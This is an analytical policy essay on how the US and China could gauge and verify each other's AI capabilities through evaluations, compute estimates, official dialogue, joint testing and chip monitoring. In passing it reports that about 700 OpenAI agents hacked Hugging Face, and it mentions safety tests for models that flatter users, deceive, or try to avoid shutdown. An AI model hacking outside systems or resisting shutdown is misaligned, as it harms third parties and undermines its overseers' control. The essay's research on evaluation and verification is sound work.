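On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance. It ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it rented, using the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it had set the model up properly.

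To combine results from different tests, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would be right about 93 percent of the time on a question that DeepSeek V4 would answer correctly half the time.

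The British estimate of the gap is smaller. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI tested only hacking, which may explain much of the difference between the estimates, but even allies testing the same weights can disagree by several months about how far behind a rival is.

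UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3, rated the model well below the best American ones. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The agencies could run only a few tests because of how they had to host the model, and its overall rating was based only on those 41 tasks.

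*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article says $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. Politicians also have a use for the results. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's AI plan for the evaluation, MeriTalk reported. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, so a slanted result would be easier to expose than a biased report from a closed laboratory.

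These tests measure a model's ability better than its developers' ability, because a score doesn't show how the model was trained. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation. If so, some of Kimi K3's score reflects Anthropic's work, and Moonshot might struggle to make the next advance alone.

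### Counting chips from space

Computing power is easier to see from outside because data centres need buildings, electricity and cooling. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The group used satellite images to work out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. It then inferred which chips were there from estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

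The operating buildings probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, so the total is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is around 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI's site record, *Huawei Horinger*, lists small clues that helped to show which buildings were running: parked cars, vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks that moving fans left in the images. The group also used a local government notice that one building had passed its completion checks. Even so, the 90 percent confidence range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, almost a fourfold difference.

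Some of China's computing power is also outside China. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese users have remote access to foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s this year. That is roughly twelve times the Horinger estimate, and it would not appear in pictures of Chinese sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless providers are required to identify their customers.

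Even if the number of a rival's chips were known, any estimate of its capability would still have a large error. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. One likely reason is that outsiders guess the computation partly from how good a model is, so they mistake better methods for more computation. Epoch AI had already warned in an essay on compute-based policy that a model's total training computation can understate its capability, because training a model to reason can improve it far more per operation than the first stage of training.

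LessWrong user backslashN (2026) concluded from Anthropic's figures that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters might already be too weak, since smaller, unmonitored clusters could train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. Either way, Horinger's 7 percent cannot be read as 7 percent of an American laboratory's capability.

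### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. They worked remotely and relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to avoid being shut down. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for deception, invented facts, resistance to being tricked by users and obedience to developers' instructions.

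The companies published their results that August. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

The exercise was useful as a second opinion on safety, but it revealed little about capability. The tests mostly measured how the models behaved, and neither company saw the other's unreleased models, training methods or staff at work. Anthropic also warned that each company knew its own models much better, so a fair comparison was difficult. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service,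 though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Anthropic has since given independent evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced "employee-like access" for METR, the evaluation group whose evidence it later redacted. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. A rival's staff would find those details useful.

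METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what access to internal data can add. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and the dates on which each model became available to most employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

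The access also let METR check a public claim that no customer could have checked by using Claude. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

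Even METR's view was incomplete. It didn't ask for or get a chance to run the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

South Africa's uranium accounts gave inspectors an upper limit on the number of bombs it could have made. Computing power is similarly scarce, and training a frontier model takes a great deal of it, but the amount needed for a given level of capability falls as methods improve. If, hypothetically, better methods halved that amount every year, a cluster one-eighth the necessary size would be large enough in three years without any new chips. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, and they would need to know about the rival's methods to set it correctly.

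Weights are also much easier to move than warheads. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and a copy works as well as the original. An inspector who confirmed that a laboratory had deleted a model could not rule out a copy abroad. But a government can still look for the large numbers of chips needed to run many copies at once.

The danger of leakage is greater than in the nuclear laboratories because some training methods can be explained in a sentence. The Glasgow physicists needed weeks of practice and help from a Moscow colleague to measure sapphire properly, but a competent AI team in 2023 could have done a lot with the advice to train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Following the advice well would still have taken work, but the team would have known where to spend its time. METR found that it could hardly describe some of Anthropic's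 redactions without revealing the sensitive information behind them.

What visitors learn also goes out of date faster. The British and American estimates put leading Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, so a six-month-old visitor's report could miss a change as large as the whole gap. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later.

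### Skill when AI writes the code

Joint work is supposed to be good at revealing tacit knowledge. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. Some of the skill that visitors once had to look for in people is therefore in the model weights, and anyone with a copy can use it. Competitors can also pay to use much of it, because the companies sell access to their coding models to the public.

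People still appear to make a large difference. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's recent acceleration.

Faster coding also has limited effects on its own. A comment on an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR gives a simple case. If half of a project's time goes on work other than coding, and that work cannot go faster, even instant coding can only double the output. This fits METR's view that the models were improving at about twice the old rate, even though Anthropic's staff said on average in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls are weak evidence, and in an earlier review METR (2026) had criticised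 Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions.

A visitor would therefore learn less from watching someone program than the Americans learned from watching the Russians build generators at Sarov. The visitor would learn more from finding out which experiments the staff had given up on and why. The staff could write much of that down, so it is secret knowledge more than tacit knowledge, and a host would guard it closely.

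### A month beside the evaluation staff

Suppose four specialists from laboratory B spend a month with the people who test models at rival laboratory A. They bring 200 programming tasks that nobody outside B has seen. When they run A's best public model in their usual way, it solves 40 percent of the tasks. A's staff then change the instructions, give the model better tools and let it work for longer, and it solves 60 percent.

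The odds of success have risen from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, which is about 140 points on CAISI's scale. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 460 points above a Chinese model that performed much like GPT-5, which was released about eight months before GPT-5.5. That is very roughly 57 points a month, so B had been underestimating A's model by about two and a half months of progress. B could have discovered this from a distance only by finding the same techniques itself.

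The visitors would also see how carefully A's staff work, including whether they read test records to catch cheating and whether they repeat a surprising result. They might pick up hints about unreleased models. If A has stopped using a difficult test, one of its models has probably solved most of it, and if the staff are writing problems far too hard for any public model, they presumably expect to need them. These inferences are reasonable, but the hosts could deliberately create the same impression.

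Evaluation staff may not know how the company trained a model, what data it used or how many chips it has, so the visitors could hardly learn these things from them. If A let them test one unreleased model, they could raise their minimum estimate of A's capability but couldn't set a maximum, because A could be running a stronger model in another building. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with far more data than a rival could expect, and was still very unsure how fast the company's models were improving.

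Both sides would give something away. B's specialists would learn A's elicitation techniques and could use them the following week to get more out of their own models. A would see B's 200 private tasks and could train on them, so they would no longer be a fair test of A's models. B's measurement would also apply only to the model it tested, and would not cover a new model that A finished a month after the visit.

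## Which joint AI work between rivals could serve as verification

Exchanging evaluation staff would reveal secrets that each laboratory could not take back, so two governments that distrust each other would probably begin with work that reveals less. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate openly. The magazine WIRED found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from both countries, or about 2.7 percent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that researchers from these two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their papers in the field without foreign co-authors.

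These papers show what the co-authors are willing to publish. They reveal little about the companies' unreleased models, so the governments' own talks could matter more.

### The official dialogue

The US and Chinese governments met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations.

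The governments announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China as saying "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry welcomed further exchanges but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

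It is unclear whether a separate November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident.

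After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Caixin dated 24 November, still gave November as the date of the next round. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. None of these accounts mentions specialists meeting to compare testing methods.

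### Can talks reveal what China can do?

Some former American officials value such talks for what Washington would learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. In July 2026 she told an audience in San Francisco that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Without talking, she said, Americans would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

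Chinese officials can read that remark too, and if the Americans are coming to look for weaknesses, China has good reason to send people who know little about those weaknesses. The officials who attend may not know much in any case, since companies build the models and, as Lim and Kok point out, the private sector has no part in the arrangement. Talks also involve no shared task that could expose an incomplete answer, such as the one Chinese weapons scientists gave Hecker in 1994 about why China needed more nuclear tests.

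Chu's claim still has some merit, because a delegation's questions show what worries it. In 1962 US officials learned something about how the Soviets rated their own computers from a cluster of Soviet requests to see American ones. But a rival could deliberately mislead its hosts by asking about problems it had already solved.

The incident channel might reveal more than the meetings. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a Chinese company's agents did something similar and Beijing reported it, American analysts would learn that those agents could do at least that much. But the reporting government would decide what to disclose, and earlier lines of communication have sometimes failed. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

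### Which subjects are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks a country takes when it cooperates with a rival on AI research. Joint research could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could also expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers want to protect from AI-assisted hacking. And the rival could use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

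They apply these risks to four areas of work on AI safety.

| Area | Main dangers | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner plants a flaw that later lets it fake compliance; inspectors learn about hardware and security | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws; check only agreed claims |
| Shared protocols | A government pushes standards that favour its own companies | Stick to established knowledge and less sensitive subjects |
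| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses common computers to build harmful systems, or tampers with them | Control how partners use the computers; share only general testing software |
| Evaluations | Elicitation techniques make the rival's models better; tests reveal knowledge of weapons or hacking | Test less sensitive traits, such as bias or false statements |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" identifies verification methods and protocols as easier areas for rivals to work on together. Verification here means checking a claim. If a company says it trained a model on a certain set of data, the checker only has to confirm or refute that, and so learns much less than an evaluator who has to find out what data the company used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries could learn about one another. It let them photograph one another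 from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Protocols are low-risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Evaluations are riskier because the techniques used in them can also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Developers have since built this technique into some of their products.

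This ranking comes from reasoning about each area, not from measuring what partners in real projects gave away. It also covers only the risks, because Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of each area for later research. The benefits matter for judging a rival's capability, since the two areas they prefer are safe largely because the partners tell each other little they did not already know. A government that wants to know how good a rival's models are would learn more from joint work on evaluations, but it would also give more away.

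Rivals' AI specialists could also try out verification methods together for a future agreement, without learning much about each other's models. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists tried out ways of measuring each other's nuclear tests. A 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty then gave each side a right to make such measurements.

### Five designs

The table rates five possible projects by the measures used for nuclear cases. Cost includes leakage and what a country would lose if the work ended suddenly.

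| Design | Depth | Coverage | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Low: each side learns how the other says it tests | Potentially wide: every developer could follow them | Low unless someone checks | Low: mostly common knowledge |
| Joint tests of published models | Medium: shows what a model does with expert help | Low: leaves out unreleased models | High: outsiders can repeat the tests | Low to medium: some elicitation methods leak |
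| Joint experiment on verification tools | Low for AI skill, high for what the tools can detect | Low at first: one prepared site | High if the hosts really try to cheat | Medium: may reveal hardware and security |
| Exchanged evaluation staff | High for the models they test | Low: the host chooses the models | Medium: visitors bring private tests, but the host can hold models back | High: private tests and elicitation methods leak |
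| Joint laboratory | Very high inside the laboratory | Very low outside it | Low as evidence about secret work elsewhere | Very high: partners share methods and models |

Shared testing protocols would make published results easier to compare, even if each country tested its models alone, which would not count as joint work by the definition used here. American and British testers disagree by several months about how far Chinese models lag, perhaps partly because they use different tests. Two countries that used the same questions, tools and number of attempts could at least rule out that cause of disagreement. A common definition of an incident would also help. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without one, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

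Countries can also use standards for political advantage. Bucknall and colleagues write that China has required foreign companies to follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely pushed through an international body, though they consider such misuse rare. Similarly, the strongest sponsor of a protocol could steer it towards measuring what that sponsor does well.

In a joint test, American and Chinese specialists would run the same published Chinese model on the same computers. The Americans would test it with their usual methods, and then the developer's staff would try to get a higher score. A large rise would show that the Americans had been underestimating this model and perhaps others from the same company. With 200 tasks, chance could account for a difference of up to about ten percentage points, so a rise of five points would be weak evidence.

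This test would do for an AI model roughly what the British laser did for the T-3 tokamak. The visitors could use their own instrument on something their hosts understood better, and anyone who doubted the result could download the model and repeat the test. But it would cover only a model the company had chosen to release. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, so China would want something in return. Those companies could offer remote access with some safeguards relaxed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025.

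A joint experiment on verification tools could use a small data centre in a third country. One team would train models there under an agreed limit on computing power and sometimes secretly break the limit, while the other tried to detect the violations with equipment that both teams had designed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international research cluster could test such methods while its users did other safety work. The inspectors would learn little about the other country's best models, but both governments would find out whether the equipment worked before relying on it at a real site.

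Exchanging staff would reveal more than a joint test but would also leak more, so governments that had never run a joint test would have little reason to start with an exchange.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

The most ambitious proposal goes well beyond testing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a race for military superiority in AI is dangerous even before anyone wins, because the country that falls behind may attack while it still can. They reject disarmament because it would mean giving up models that could also cure diseases and create great wealth. But a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could end the race by sharing its best one.

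A country could share a good model and secretly keep a better one. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose merging leading laboratories from both countries, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best one in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it and recruit top researchers with high pay. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it for each country, and the two countries would split the computing power for running it about equally.

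Researchers at such a laboratory would know each other's abilities better than any inspector could. But the plan works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of everyone else, and its staff could not tell whether it was ahead. Either government could also take home its copy of the joint model, secretly train it further and end up with a better model than its partner's. If that extra training took a tenth of the computing power used for the original model, a fairly small hidden group of chips would be enough.

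ITER has a milder version of the problem, since China shares the project's know-how while building its own reactor at home. In a military race, a joint AI laboratory would also need formal inspections, because each partner would want the others checked for hidden data centres.

A government with a better project at home would want its best researchers to work there, and their colleagues at the laboratory would notice if several of them left. Their departure would be a useful warning, but a weak one, because people change jobs for many reasons and a government could leave its best researchers in place to avoid suspicion.

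Microsoft's research institute in China, which opened in 1998, shows how such a laboratory could benefit both sides and spread its skills. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning. The institute's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Goldstein and Salib would welcome this spread of skills between rivals, though critics of exchanges with China would call it leakage.

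### Checks on chips and data centres

Proposals for formal AI verification focus on computing power, which is easier to count than skill. Inspectors could visit data centres to confirm how many chips they hold, or spot-check chip shipments. Security features in the chips, or separate devices attached to them, could record how much computing a training run used. Companies could also prove certain statements about a model, such as what data they trained it on, without handing over the model.

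Much of this equipment does not exist in a form rivals could trust. Bucknall and colleagues call hardware verification a young field and say the devices would have to resist physical tampering. Devices that do not depend on a chip's design could protect some secrets, because a country would not have to explain its hardware to inspectors. They could also ease China's likely suspicion of any monitoring feature inside an American chip.

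Even good records would leave room for cheating. Dean and Larsen hope to achieve a 6 percent error by logging every job. For computing power equal to a million H100s, that error would leave the equivalent of up to 60,000 H100s unaccounted for, about three-quarters of the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site.

Formal checks could cover all of a country's declared data centres, which no joint project would. They could show that a company had used far more computing power than it claimed, even if its staff made a good impression and its published models were modest. They would miss better training methods, the researchers' skill and how well someone can elicit a model's abilities. Joint tests can reveal some of that, but not what happens in a building the visitors never enter. Neither approach would reliably find a hidden copy of the weights.

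Chip records and joint testing could work together much as seismology and the 1988 experiment did, when one well-measured explosion helped analysts interpret the seismic signals from others. Chip records need similar calibration because they show how much computing went into a model but not how capable it is. If a company let inspectors confirm the computing behind one published model and let a joint team test it thoroughly, analysts could make better guesses about the capabilities of the company's other models.

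AI specialists would have to repeat the calibration because training methods can improve within months, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same for decades. A company that had just found a much better method would have good reason to refuse.

### Chips, copying and company secrets

Critics of working with China have a strong practical objection. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to slow its progress, and a joint project could undo part of that effort even if no chips were shipped. If Chinese engineers learned a method that halved the computing they needed for a given model, they would gain as much as they would from doubling the chips they used for it.

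American officials left chips out of their September proposal for incident alerts, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That may have made the proposal easier to discuss, but negotiators could hardly avoid the subject in an agreement to count chips. An honest Chinese declaration might reveal chips imported in breach of American rules, or show Washington which foreign data centres to cut off next. Each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to hide what it has, and in November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

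Copying is another obstacle. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them. China called the accusation groundless. Whoever is right, American companies will be reluctant to give Chinese testers generous access to an unreleased model. Tests of published Chinese models avoid this problem, as long as the Americans do not bring their best elicitation methods.

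The companies may be harder to persuade than the governments. At Sarov, Americans dealt with a state institute whose director wanted money and partners. American AI companies already have money, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and it would presumably show a Chinese rival far less. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would change little because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

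These objections apply most strongly to exchanging staff and setting up a joint laboratory. They apply much less to testing a model that is already public, or to trying out monitoring equipment on ordinary chips and a small model built for the purpose. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American research organisation, has similarly suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

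### What a first trial would have to show

A first trial would be useful only if the inspectors could fail it. Suppose the hosts carry out 20 training runs in the shared data centre and toss a coin before each one to decide whether to break the agreed limit. The inspectors then say which runs broke it. Someone who guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2 percent of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the tools worked. The hosts would need an incentive to cheat well, such as a prize for every violation the inspectors missed. The organisers should also publish the number of false alarms, since frequent accusations against honest companies would undermine an agreement.

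The partners would also have to measure leakage. Each could give its own specialists everything the other side had taken away and ask them to reconstruct the host's methods. If the specialists learned anything valuable, the partners should change the equipment before using it anywhere sensitive.

To test whether joint work improves estimates of capability, each government could ask two groups of analysts to predict how a published model would perform on a new set of difficult tasks. One group would have the joint team's report and the other only public information. Both would seal their predictions before anyone ran the tasks. If the first group did no better, the joint work would have helped relations without improving the estimates. The same groups could later predict how the company's next model would perform, which would show how quickly the joint team's knowledge went out of date.

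The tools should also remain usable if the partners stop cooperating. American and Chinese specialists should each be able to build the monitoring equipment, check it for hidden flaws and interpret its readings without the other's help.

All this would have to happen quickly. The test-ban delegations in Geneva negotiated for a year and a half before their governments proposed joint experiments. If AI negotiators took that long, they would be testing their tools on chips and models that both countries had already replaced.
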